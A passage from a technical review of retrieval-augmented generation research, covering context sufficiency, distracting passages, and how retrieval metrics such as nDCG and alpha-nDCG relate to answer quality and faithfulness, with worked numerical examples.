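| FLAMe, a smaller grading model | No | 87.8% | 85.3% | 93.5% |
| Entailment model | Yes | 82.6% | 93.8% | 72.6% |
| Search for the answer string | Yes | 80.9% | 87.0% | 75.8% |

Precision is the share of contexts labelled sufficient that really were sufficient, and recall is the share of sufficient contexts that the method found. The percentages imply that 62 of the 115 contexts were sufficient and that Gemini made eight mistakes, labelling four insufficient contexts as sufficient and missing four sufficient ones. With so few cases, its true accuracy on similar material could be from about 87% to 96%.

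In the last row, searching for the answer string missed 15 of the 62 sufficient contexts and wrongly accepted 7 insufficient ones. This matters for the earlier experiments because sorting by string alone will mislabel some passages, which probably makes the measured gap between passages with and without the answer smaller than the real one.

Using the Gemini grader, Joren and colleagues found that popular benchmarks often supply insufficient context. In Musique, whose questions need two to four steps of reasoning, the context was insufficient for 55.4% of the sampled questions, even though the passages come with the benchmark. The context was sufficient much more often in FreshQA, where people had picked web pages that support the answers. Allowing 10,000 tokens of context instead of 6,000 made practically no difference, so length doesn't explain most of the gap.

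They then tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Gemma 27B. All the models did better with sufficient context, but even then they gave wrong answers more often than they declined to answer. In some cases the passages contained the necessary facts and the model failed to combine them. In others, the passages contradicted the benchmark's own answer, so the model may not have been at fault.

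Retrieval also made the models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieved passages and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's changed little, from 34.4% to 31.2%. As in Ren and colleagues' experiment, having material on the subject seems to make models more confident, whether or not it contains the answer.

Even so, the models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues give several reasons:

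- The model already knew the answer.
- The question was a yes-or-no question or offered a short list of options, so a guess could be right.
- The passages supplied part of a chain and the model supplied the rest.
- The model worked through more steps of reasoning than the grader did.
- The question was ambiguous, and the model guessed the intended meaning.
- The grader or the answer checker made a mistake.

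They think prior knowledge explains most of these correct answers. But models also got some questions right with insufficient context that they got wrong with no context, so a passage can help a model even when it doesn't contain enough information to answer the question.

A system that declines whenever the passages fall short would throw away many correct answers. Filters that use an entailment check to discard passages run a similar risk. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its confidence, and declined when the combined score was low. Among the questions the system answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10 percent for Gemini, GPT and Gemma, though the sufficiency label did not help for Gemma on Musique.

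### A negative correlation with relevance

If on-topic passages that lack the answer do harm, a higher average relevance score might go with worse answers. Hua, Castellucci and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics*, but the result is much narrower than it sounds.

One method is designed to estimate a passage's utility from the generator's confidence, without knowing the correct answer. It takes the generator's confidence in the answer it gives with the passages and subtracts its confidence in the answer it gives without them. The best version uses entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it strongly favours one. It counts only words whose entropy changes noticeably when the passages are removed, because words like "the answer is" are always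 predictable.

In a test of the measure, Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5 7B received the 2,889 test questions from Natural Questions in two versions. One version included the gold passage and the retriever's top four passages, and the other included the gold passage and four random ones.

| | Phi-4 | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with retrieved passages | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy with random passages | 91.4% | 88.2% |
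| Questions only the retrieved version got right | 58 | 93 |
| Questions only the random version got right | 186 | 321 |
| Questions with the same result | 2,645 | 2,475 |

Hua and colleagues calculated Kendall's tau on the questions where the two versions gave different results. The retriever always gives random passages a lower score, so average relevance "predicts" that the retrieved version will win every time. For Phi-4 this was right 58 times and wrong 186 times:

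$$\tau = \frac{58 - 186}{58 + 186} = -0.52$$

For Qwen 2.5 7B, tau is −0.55. These figures contain no more information than the counts, which cover 8% of the questions for Phi-4 and 14% for Qwen. They show that when a prompt already contains the passage with the answer, filling the remaining space with the next most relevant passages can be worse than filling it with unrelated text. This agrees with Mazuryk and colleagues' result, since random passages can beat related ones by doing little harm. The figures don't show that relevance scores are bad for finding the passage with the answer, because that passage was in every prompt.

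The confidence measure had a positive tau, 0.32 for Phi-4 and 0.38 for Qwen, and picked the better version 66% and 69% of the time. Always choosing the random passages would have been right 76% and 78% of the time. That rule would be useless in a real system, but its higher accuracy shows that the confidence measure is far from a reliable test of utility.

### Newer models and their internal representations

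Most of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, used three from 2025: Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-Next 80B. They had GPT-5 sort retrieved passages into relevant ones, which contain the answer or part of the support for it, and distracting ones. Their "relevant" is thus close to answer support. They took random passages from the results retrieved for a different question. They also split the questions into easy ones, which a model could answer with no passages, and hard ones.

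When the only passage was a distracting one, the newer models often declined to answer. On hard TriviaQA questions, Gemma 3 declined 74% of the time and gave a wrong answer 25% of the time. With a random passage it declined 98% of the time. But it also declined questions it could have answered. On easy questions its accuracy was 8.5% with a distracting passage and 1.7% with a random one, while the base version, before training to follow instructions, scored 79.5% and 89.4%. A newer model's resistance to distraction can therefore come mostly from declining when the passages look unhelpful.

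The results with a relevant passage in the prompt are more useful for judging distraction. The table shows their averages over the three models and four datasets.

| Passages in the prompt | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| One relevant | 87% | 62% |
| One relevant + three random | 85% | 59% |
| One relevant + three distracting | 81% | 48% |
| All 20 retrieved, unfiltered | 87% | 53% |

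Yeh and Li conclude that one relevant passage largely protects a model from the others and that systems may not need to filter aggressively, but this holds only for easy questions. On hard questions, three distracting passages lowered scores by 14 points on average, and every model lost at least 8 points on every dataset. Qwen3-Next lost 24 points on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects. People mostly use retrieval for questions the model can't already answer, so the results on hard questions are probably the better guide.

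At each layer, a model turns every word of the prompt into a list of numbers, called a representation. Yeh and Li also compared the representations of the last word, which directly determine how the answer starts. In Llama 4 Scout, prompts with relevant, distracting and random passages looked much the same at layer 12. By layer 23, those with random passages had separated from the other two, but prompts with relevant and distracting passages stayed mixed until about layer 35 and still overlapped at the end.

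Distraction may persist because the model can identify off-topic passages in its early layers but needs nearly all of its layers to determine whether an on-topic passage contains the answer. The evidence is only suggestive because it comes from a single position in the prompt, and the model could hold clearer information about the passages at earlier words.

### Real evidence

Many experiments on context use rely on text that researchers constructed rather than retrieved. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* introduces DRUID, a dataset of fact-checked claims that can be used to check whether this changes the results. The paper compares DRUID with two constructed datasets, CounterFact and ConflictQA, using Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

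They asked each model whether a claim was true, with and without the evidence, and measured how the probabilities of "True", "False" and "None" changed. They divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction, then averaged the three, counting a change as positive if it went the way the evidence pointed. Suppose the claim is that the Millbrook bridge opened in 1935 and the evidence is P2, which refutes it:

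| Answer | Without evidence | With P2 | Scaled change | Wanted direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 / 0.5 = −0.60 | Down | 0.60 |
| False | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 / 0.7 = 0.57 | Up | 0.57 |
| None | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 / 0.2 = −0.50 | Down | 0.50 |

The score is (0.60 + 0.57 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.56 on a scale from −1 to 1. A negative score means the model moved away from the evidence.

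On the constructed datasets, the models used supporting evidence far more than refuting evidence, and refuting evidence often pushed them in the wrong direction. Real evidence rarely pushed them in the wrong direction, but supporting evidence had less effect. Evidence also contradicts what a model already believes more often in the constructed datasets than in real evidence. For Llama 3.1 8B, 97% of the supporting evidence in CounterFact contradicted the model's beliefs, compared with 58% in DRUID, which uses real evidence.

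How closely the evidence matched the claim's topic also mattered less when the evidence was real. In ConflictQA, Llama relied more on supporting evidence that shared more words with the claim. In DRUID, which uses real evidence, word overlap hardly predicted whether the model used the evidence, and neither did any other single feature of the text. Evidence from fact-checking websites had more influence, perhaps because those articles address the claim directly and reach a clear verdict.

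These results come from two small models and from fact-checking, so they may not carry over to question answering, but they support the objection that constructed passages can exaggerate an effect. That objection is relevant to the passages Claude wrote for Amiraz and colleagues, but not to their whole result, because ordinary retrieval followed by reranking produced the most distracting passage for about half of the questions. Random passages are even more artificial, since a retriever rarely returns anything so unrelated. The case for support doesn't depend on them, because it rests on comparing on-topic passages with and without the answer.

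### From passages to retrievers

In all the experiments with a gold passage, the researchers put the answer in the prompt themselves. The results show how changing the passages affects a generator, but not that a retriever built to find support would change them in the same way. A better retriever finds the answer more often, but the passages it still returns without the answer tend to be more distracting.

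Amiraz and colleagues found that higher-ranked irrelevant passages were more distracting to the generator, and that adding a reranker made the irrelevant passages in the top five more distracting still. Cuconasu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they took distracting passages from ADORE, a retriever trained on hard negatives. With one ADORE passage beside the gold passage, Llama 2 scored 40.7%, compared with 42.8% when the distracting passage came from the original retriever.

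Harder distractors could cancel out the benefit of finding the gold passage more often. Suppose that a retriever finds the gold passage for 70% of questions and that its other passages are weak distractors. Amiraz and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B is 80.1% accurate with the gold passage and a weak distractor, 73.9% with the gold passage and a hard distractor, and 12.8% when the passages lack the answer. Overall accuracy is then 0.70 × 80.1 + 0.30 × 12.8 = 59.9%. If a reranker raises the share of questions with the gold passage to 75% but leaves hard distractors beside it, accuracy falls to 0.75 × 73.9 + 0.25 × 12.8 = 58.6%. The reranker would have to raise the share to 77% to match the original accuracy. These shares are invented, and a real reranker wouldn't turn every weak distractor into a hard one, so the true penalty is probably smaller.

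Cuconasu and colleagues' comparison of two real retrievers points the other way. BM25, an older method that matches words, had the answer in its top four passages for 52% of questions, compared with 48% for the neural retriever Contriever. Llama 2's accuracy was about 3 to 4 points higher with BM25. But they compared only one pair of retrievers, using the prompt that Mazuryk and colleagues showed to be faulty. Estimating the net effect requires testing many retrieval systems with the same generator, as in studies that correlate retrieval scores with how many nuggets the answers cover.

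## Whether better relevance scores predict better answers

Developers often choose a retriever by its relevance scores on a benchmark, because scoring a ranked list takes much less work than generating answers and grading them. This works only if retrievers with better scores lead to better answers. Samuel, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Relevance: On the Relationship Between Retrieval and RAG Information Coverage*. Relevance scores were a poor guide to the quality of the answer to any one complex request. But when averaged over many requests, they predicted which retrievers led to better answers about as well as scores based on support did, at least in a simple pipeline.

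### Scoring coverage

A long answer needs several pieces of information, so a retriever should find passages that cover all of them without repeating the same one. Subtopic recall is the share of a question's nuggets that appear anywhere in the top passages. Alpha-nDCG, which Charles Clarke and colleagues introduced in 2008, works like nDCG but gives a passage less credit for a nugget that higher-ranked passages already contain. The passage at rank *k* earns

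$$g_k = \sum_{i \in d_k} (1-\alpha)^{c_{i,k}}$$

where the sum runs over the nuggets in the passage and $c_{i,k}$ is the number of higher-ranked passages that contain nugget *i*. With the usual α of 0.5, a nugget earns 1 the first time, 0.5 the second and 0.25 the third. The rest of the calculation is the same as for nDCG.

Suppose a user wants a short history of the Millbrook bridge that covers four facts, or nuggets: the year, the builder, the design and the cost. Three retrievers each return three passages. A judge who counts any passage about the bridge as relevant gives all nine the same grade. No passage in the collection contains more than one nugget, and none gives the cost.

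| Passages returned | Relevance nDCG | nDCG with nugget labels | Alpha-nDCG | Subtopic recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three that give the year | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| One each on the year, builder and design | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Three about the annual fireworks on the bridge | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Samuel and colleagues score the answers by grounded nugget coverage, the share of nuggets that the answer states with a citation to a document that contains them. An answer that gives the year as 1931 and cites P1 gets no credit for the year.

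### The experiment

Samuel and colleagues built 15 retrieval stacks from five retrievers, each used alone or with one of two rerankers, Qwen3-8B Reranker and Rank1-7B. Four of the retrievers were BM25, PLAID-X, a learned sparse model (which matches weighted words) and Qwen3-8B Embed. The fifth merged the results of the last three. Llama-70B-Instruct then wrote answers in four pipelines, each of which could process 50 documents:

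- One query: GPT-Researcher searches once with the user's question.
- Three queries: GPT-Researcher adds two queries of its own.
- Ten queries: a system called Bullet List writes ten search queries, extracts facts from the top five documents for each, and groups the facts.
- Iterative: a LangGraph pipeline reads what it has found, looks for gaps, searches again, then drafts and revises.

The requests came from two 2024 TREC tracks. NeuCLIR supplied 19 report requests, each with a paragraph about a problem and a description of the user, to be answered from more than ten million news articles in Chinese, Persian and Russian. The RAG track supplied 55 short questions, such as why trade-offs matter to a business's success. The iterative pipeline needed a lot of resources, so it ran only on the report requests.

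### Question by question

The table gives the Pearson correlation between each retrieval score and the coverage of the answer. This correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Each value pools every combination of question and stack, 285 pairs for the report requests.

| Retrieval score (top 20) | Reports: one query | Three | Ten | Iterative | Short questions: one query | Three | Ten |
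|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-nDCG | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Subtopic recall | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| nDCG with nugget labels | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| nDCG with relevance labels | 0.14 | −0.01 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

On the report requests, relevance scores barely predict answer quality. The last two rows are the most informative comparison because they use the same formula with different labels. In the one-query pipeline, replacing relevance labels with labels that mark whether a document contains a nugget raises the correlation from 0.14 to 0.43.

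On the short questions, the same replacement lowers the correlation in all three pipelines, and only alpha-nDCG correlates better than relevance in all three. Samuel and colleagues suggest that a single very relevant document can often answer a short question. The labels probably matter too, because the RAG track's relevance grades require part of an answer from grade 2 upwards and so partly measure support. The nugget labels for these questions are also noisier, because Llama-70B had to infer which documents contained which nuggets.

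Even at the highest correlation, 0.56, alpha-nDCG accounts for only about 31% of the variation in coverage, so no retrieval score can reliably predict which individual answers will be incomplete.

### Averages over many questions

Someone choosing a retriever cares more about which stack does best on average than about single questions. Samuel and colleagues therefore also averaged each stack's scores over all questions and correlated the averages across the 15 stacks.

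| Retrieval score (top 20) | Reports: one query | Three | Ten | Iterative | Short questions: one query | Three | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-nDCG | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| nDCG with relevance labels | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.91 |

In the one-query pipeline, relevance does as well as alpha-nDCG, although question by question on the reports it had a correlation of only 0.14. Both results can be true because questions differ in ways that have nothing to do with the retriever. One request may have many relevant documents but nuggets that are hard to find, while another has few relevant documents and easy nuggets. Here is an invented case with three stacks and two questions, showing relevance nDCG and then answer coverage:

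| Stack | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.55, 0.50 |
| B | 0.85, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.75 | 0.60, 0.55 |
| C | 0.90, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.80 | 0.65, 0.60 |

On each question, the stack with the better relevance score gives the better answer, and the correlation between the stacks' average relevance and answer scores is 1. But pooling all six pairs of scores gives a correlation of −0.93, because the question with the higher relevance scores has the worse answers. Averaging removes the differences between questions and leaves only the differences between stacks.

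With only 15 averages, a correlation below about 0.51 could easily be due to chance, even if the stacks were independent. They aren't, because one retriever is a mixture of three others and all five share the same two rerankers.

A few weak stacks also strongly affect the correlations. On the short questions, the three BM25 stacks have the lowest relevance scores and the worst answers in the one-query pipeline. Without them, the published averages give a correlation of −0.13 for relevance and 0.06 for alpha-nDCG, down from 0.69 for both. So on these questions the scores separate BM25 from modern retrievers but don't help anyone choose among the modern ones. Clarke and Dietz found the same problem with rankings from model judges. On the report requests, the correlations without BM25 are still 0.61 for relevance and 0.53 for alpha-nDCG.

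One outlying run similarly lowers the correlations in the three-query pipeline. BM25 with the Qwen3 reranker scored 0.263 on the short questions, while every other run on them scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Without that run, the correlation rises from 0.51 to 0.78 for relevance and from 0.40 to 0.70 for alpha-nDCG.

### Better relevance, same answers

The retrieval scores are more direct evidence of whether improving relevance also improves support. The table shows these scores for the short questions, along with answer coverage in the one-query pipeline. Each cell gives the result for the retriever alone, then with the Qwen3 reranker, then with Rank1.

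| Retriever | Relevance nDCG | Alpha-nDCG | Answer coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.263 / 0.410 / 0.369 | 0.450 / 0.633 / 0.646 | 0.496 / 0.510 / 0.512 |
| PLAID-X | 0.493 / 0.606 / 0.542 | 0.709 / 0.718 / 0.730 | 0.599 / 0.585 / 0.589 |
| Learned sparse | 0.473 / 0.578 / 0.537 | 0.667 / 0.697 / 0.733 | 0.568 / 0.519 / 0.587 |
| Qwen3-8B Embed | 0.547 / 0.605 / 0.548 | 0.683 / 0.705 / 0.742 | 0.592 / 0.562 / 0.557 |
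| Three merged | 0.587 / 0.623 / 0.609 | 0.705 / 0.709 / 0.739 | 0.608 / 0.582 / 0.570 |

Both rerankers raised relevance and alpha-nDCG for every retriever, so the two metrics tended to improve together on this data. But the Qwen3 reranker always scored higher on relevance and Rank1 always scored higher on alpha-nDCG, so a developer choosing between them by relevance would pick the one that covers the nuggets less well. With PLAID-X, the Qwen3 reranker raised the relevance of the top 20 documents from 0.493 to 0.606 but lowered their subtopic recall from 0.919 to 0.903, meaning they contained slightly fewer of the nuggets.

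Adding a reranker mostly didn't improve the answers. Across the three pipelines that ran on the short questions, it raised coverage in 9 of 30 comparisons, lowered it in 20 and left it unchanged in one. Most of the changes were only a few points, so it is safer to conclude that reranking made no difference than that it did harm.

There are two likely reasons. The one-query pipeline reads the top 50 documents and the rerankers reorder the top 100, so moving a document from 30th place to 5th improves the score even though the generator would have read it anyway. There was also little left to gain from better retrieval. Apart from BM25, the stacks already had 87% to 94% of the nuggets in their top 20 documents, but the answers covered only 52% to 66%, so the bottleneck was how Llama used the documents.

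Reranking helped more on the report requests, where subtopic recall started lower. It raised coverage in 7 of 10 comparisons in the one-query pipeline. The Qwen3 reranker also scored higher than Rank1 on both relevance and alpha-nDCG for these requests, so the disagreement between the two rerankers may be specific to the short questions.

### When the pipeline writes its own queries

Every retrieval score became a weaker predictor of coverage as the pipelines wrote more of their own queries for the report requests. In the iterative pipeline, no average retrieval score had a correlation with coverage above 0.29. This is partly because the scores are for the list retrieved for the user's original request, while the generator reads a different list. The pipeline can also recover from a poor first search by trying different words. In that pipeline, BM25 without a reranker and the merged retriever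 with Rank1 both led to a coverage of 0.490, although their alpha-nDCG scores were 0.349 and 0.653.

The extra searching helped most where retrieval was worst. With plain BM25, coverage rose from 0.449 with one query to 0.570 with ten. With the merged retriever and the Qwen3 reranker, coverage fell slightly, from 0.611 to 0.597. The iterative pipeline reached only 0.546.

Results from the 2025 RAG track fit this pattern. Upadhyay and colleagues list several retrieval runs by one group, with nDCG over the top 30 ranging from 0.54 to 0.66. Four of the group's answer runs appear to have used those retrievers in a LangGraph pipeline, and their answers all contained between 27% and 29% of the vital nuggets. The run that apparently used the weakest retriever tied for the best of the four. Another run by the same group, which apparently paired the strongest retriever with GPT-5, reached 47%. The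 results cover 22 narratives, and the pairings of retrievers and answers are inferred from the run names.

### nDCG and accuracy on factual questions

A short factual question has one nugget, so correctness matters far more than coverage. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More for RAG*, compared nDCG with answer quality on 2,724 questions from Natural Questions. BM25 supplied five candidate passages for each question, and Qwen2.5-7B wrote answers from either the best one or all five. The researchers scored the answers by token F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer and penalises both missing and extra words.

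| Method | nDCG, one passage | F1, one passage | nDCG, five passages | F1, five passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 0.052 | 0.176 | 0.082 | 0.230 |
| BGE reranker | 0.090 | 0.217 | 0.100 | 0.231 |
| Cross-encoder reranker | 0.092 | 0.221 | 0.101 | 0.230 |
| Yes/no prompt | 0.054 | 0.191 | 0.083 | 0.231 |
| Query likelihood | 0.059 | 0.190 | 0.085 | 0.233 |
| Information Gain Pruning, lenient | 0.072 | 0.240 | 0.084 | 0.254 |
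| Information Gain Pruning, strict | 0.042 | 0.261 | 0.046 | 0.268 |

Information Gain Pruning keeps only passages that make the generator more certain of its answer. Its strict version has the lowest nDCG and the highest F1 in both settings. Song and colleagues conclude that relevance predicts answer quality weakly, and that with five passages the correlation can even be negative. The results for the seven methods support this. The Spearman correlation between nDCG and F1, which compares the order of the methods on the two scores, is 0.11 with one passage and −0.54 with five.

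That conclusion depends heavily on the two pruning rows. Among the other five methods, which are ordinary rankers, relevance and answer quality have a Spearman correlation of 0.9 when the generator gets one passage. With five passages, the relevance rerankers could only reorder the same five, and F1 barely moved. Pruning can leave passages out, but nDCG gives no credit for removing a bad one. Under the strict setting, the average one-passage prompt on Natural Questions was less than half its usual length, so the generator must often have had no passage.

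The nDCG scores are also very low for a measure with a maximum of 1. Most questions probably had no passage labelled relevant among the five candidates, since the labels come from a different benchmark's version of the data.

### Labels from the answer and from the generator

Another way to approach the problem is to keep the ranked lists fixed and change what counts as a good passage. Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared four kinds of label:

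- Source article: the passage comes from a document that the benchmark lists as a source for the answer.
- Model relevance: Mistral 7B considers the passage relevant.
- Answer string: the passage contains the correct answer.
- eRAG: the generator receives the passage alone, and the quality of its answer becomes the label.

Kendall's tau measures how well nDCG, calculated with each kind of label, tracks the quality of the final answers. The results are for 50 passages retrieved by BM25.

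| Label | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source article | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Model relevance | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Answer string | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| eRAG | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

The first label is close to topical relevance because it counts every passage in the right article as positive. If P1 and P2 came from the same article on the Millbrook bridge, both would be positive. Requiring the passage to contain the answer at least doubled the correlation on all three datasets. The generator was T5-small, which has 60 million parameters and is tiny by today's standards, so the sizes of the correlations are mainly of historical interest.

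eRAG's lead is partly built in. If the generator already knows an answer, it answers correctly with any passage, so both the labels and the final answer look good however poor the retrieval was. A later test by Trappolini and colleagues removed this advantage. For each question, they gave the model ten different sets of five passages and checked whether each retrieval score ranked the sets by how good the answers were. Since the question stayed the same, the model's prior knowledge couldn't separate the sets. eRAG's Spearman correlation ranged from −0.13 to 0.44 across six models from 2023 to 2025 and five datasets. Trappolini and colleagues blame its neglect of distracting passages and the word-overlap score they used to grade its answers.

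In the same test, nDCG did better, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.75. Its labels marked a passage as relevant only if it contained the information needed to answer, so here nDCG measured support. Simple precision, the share of the five passages that contain the answer, correlated more strongly than nDCG in all 30 combinations of model and dataset, so a passage's position in the prompt seems to matter less than nDCG's weighting implies. The paper's own score, UDCG, also subtracts points for distracting passages, and it too correlated more strongly than nDCG in all 30. These correlations may be higher than a working system would show, because half the sets contained no relevant passage and an answer counted as correct only if its set contained one.

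A comparison with human ratings supports the same conclusion. In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026), one of the best predictors of how people rated the answers was RAGChecker's claim recall metric, which measures how much of the reference answer the retrieved text contains. Its correlation with the ratings was close to 0.7. According to the paper, retrieval quality alone probably does not explain such a high correlation. Questions whose answers are easy to find in the documents may also be easier to answer well.

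### Predicting whether a passage will help

A working system has no relevance labels, so a developer deciding whether to use the retrieved passages has to estimate their value. In *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026) tested five existing methods for estimating how relevant a ranked list is, using 3,610 questions from Natural Questions and Llama 3 8B. Some methods use the highest retrieval score, for example, and others use how similar the top documents are to one another. They then compared these estimates with the quality of the answer and the utility of the passages, both measured in F1.

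With two passages, individual relevance estimates had Spearman correlations of −0.13 to 0.30 with answer quality and −0.06 to 0.20 with utility. Adding the model's confidence in its answer, how predictable the passages were to the model, and measures of readability and document quality raised the correlations to about 0.37 to 0.40 for quality and 0.25 to 0.26 for utility. Utility is harder to predict because it also depends on the model's existing knowledge.

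A relevant passage can also make a model's answer worse. For a question about who won the most MVP awards in the NBA, the passage the benchmark labels relevant describes a player who won "the award a record six times" but never names him. Llama correctly answered Kareem Abdul-Jabbar without the passage but answered incorrectly with it. A relevance judge would probably still score this passage highly, but an answer-support judge should not.

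The link between retrieval and answer quality is again much clearer in averages than in single questions. Tian and colleagues' three retrieval set-ups had average F1 scores of 0.33, 0.40 and 0.48. Replacing BM25 with a stronger retriever raised average answer quality considerably, but nobody could predict very well which questions would benefit.

### Limits of the evidence on coverage

Samuel and colleagues tested few stacks and questions, and Llama-70B both wrote the answers and labeled which documents contained which nuggets for the short questions. If Llama overlooks a nugget in a document, it will probably leave that nugget out of the answer too, which would make the nugget-based scores look like better predictors than they are. By human relevance grades, 69% of the documents Llama labeled as containing a nugget were relevant, and it found 90% of the relevant documents. The bias is less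 of a concern for the report requests, because their nugget labels didn't depend on Llama.

The measure of answer quality also favours retrieval, since it counts a nugget only if the answer cites a document that contains it. Samuel and colleagues repeated the analysis of the report requests with MiRAGE, an evaluator whose coverage score doesn't require citations. The correlation between average alpha-nDCG and coverage fell from 0.81 to 0.68 in the one-query pipeline and from 0.49 to 0.31 with three queries, and stayed at 0.46 with ten. In another test, a model wrote articles about major news events from retrieved videos. Better retrieval was associated with more accurate articles but lower coverage. The correlation with coverage was −0.58 for alpha-nDCG and −0.68 for relevance. The model probably knew these events from its training data. Coverage also varied by only about four points across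 the ten stacks, so the negative correlations may not mean much.

### Faithfulness to the passages

Samuel and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, so an answer could cover every nugget with good citations and still add unsupported claims without lowering its score.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) measured faithfulness across many pipelines that varied eight components, including the retriever, the reranker and the checks on the answer. GPT-5.1 wrote the answers and graded their faithfulness. The correlation between nDCG over the top ten results and faithfulness was −0.01. The choice of embedding model mattered most for nDCG and hardly at all for faithfulness, which depended mainly on how the system rewrote queries and whether it verified its evidence. In a separate comparison of four complete pipelines, the one with the best nDCG (0.86)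 had a faithfulness of 0.74, while one that repeatedly checked its answers had an nDCG of 0.80 and a faithfulness of 0.92.

A correlation near zero isn't surprising, because faithfulness is measured against whatever the system retrieved. A generator that receives only P1 and writes that the bridge has three stone arches is perfectly faithful, although the retriever failed to find the date. The grades are also noisy, which pushes any correlation towards zero. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed only moderately with GPT-5.1 on the same examples (a kappa of 0.35). The main comparison used just 93 questions for retrieval and 56 for answers. Very poor retrieval may still hurt faithfulness, since the fastest of the four pipelines had both the lowest nDCG (0.54) and the lowest faithfulness (0.52), though it was also the simplest in other respects.

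## Retrievers and rerankers trained for support instead of relevance

A retriever learns what a good passage is from its training labels. Each training question *q* usually comes with one good passage $d_+$ and several bad ones, and training adjusts the model to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,d_+)}}{\sum_{d} e^{s(q,d)}}$$

Here *s* is the model's matching score, and the sum runs over the good passage and the bad ones. The loss is small when the good passage scores far above the rest. The formula is the same whatever the labels mean. If every passage about the Millbrook bridge is labeled good, the model learns to match topics, but if P2 is labeled good and P1 bad, it has to learn that being about the bridge isn't enough.

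Since 2023, researchers have replaced relevance labels with several other signals, including entailment, the probability the generator assigns to the right answer, and a language model's ratings of which passages are useful. Answer scores mostly improved by a few points. Many of the comparisons also changed something else, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the new objective.

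### Entailment tuning

In *Improve Dense Passage Retrieval with Entailment Tuning*, Dai, Liu and Xiong (2024) first had existing retrievers score a statement against text that supports it, text on the same subject that doesn't, and random text. The scores easily separated supporting text from random text, but often failed to separate it from text that was merely on the same subject. A retriever like this finds P1 and P2 easily but can't reliably tell which one has the date.

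Their method uses a set of rules for six types of question to turn each question into an existence claim, a statement of what the question takes for granted. For example, "When did the Millbrook bridge open?" becomes "There exists a known time when the Millbrook bridge opened."

If *p* is a passage, *a* the answer and *c* the claim, then

$$(p \to a) \land (a \to c) \;\Rightarrow\; (p \to c)$$

P2 entails that the bridge opened in 1931, which entails that it opened at some time, so P2 entails the claim. Any passage that entails the answer must therefore entail the claim, but a passage can entail the claim without entailing the answer. P1 arguably does (at least without the word "known"), because most people who read that the bridge has three stone arches would infer that it opened at some point, but no year follows from that. P3 is a clearer case, because it states that the bridge opened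 but gives no year. Testing whether a passage entails the claim is therefore closer to a strict check of topic than to a check of answer support.

Dai and colleagues also write out a passage, the words "entails that", and the claim, then hide about 80% of the claim and train the model to fill it in from the passage. The passages come from the positive examples in ordinary retrieval data, so the model mostly practises on passages like P2. They add two public collections of sentence pairs that people have labelled for inference, then train the retriever as usual with the loss above.

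The baseline is the same model without the extra stage. The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions queries for which a correct passage appeared as the first result or among the first 100.

| Starting model | First result, baseline | First result, tuned | First 100, baseline | First 100, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 45.21 | 48.53 | 86.07 | 86.43 |
| RoBERTa | 43.07 | 45.24 | 84.88 | 85.68 |
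| RetroMAE | 47.95 | 49.53 | 87.80 | 87.80 |
| Condenser | 47.62 | 49.75 | 87.01 | 87.29 |

The tuned retrievers ranked a correct passage first more often but hardly ever found one that the baseline had missed entirely. Answers improved less than the rankings. With T5-large as the reader, exact-match accuracy rose from 50.28% to 51.36% on Natural Questions and from 52.97% to 53.08% on TriviaQA. For longer answers written by Llama 2 7B and 13B, GPT-4's correctness grades rose by 0.01 to 0.08 on a five-point scale, too little to mean much. The T5 reader combines all the retrieved passages, so moving the right one to the top helps it less than it would help a person scanning a list.

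Rewriting the question as a claim seems to matter. When Dai and colleagues joined the passage to the original question instead, 45.79% of first results were correct, barely above the baseline. They note that the method suits only questions where the user wants an answer that follows from the text. Someone looking for arguments on both sides of a debate also needs passages that contradict the claim.

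### Training on the probability of the right answer

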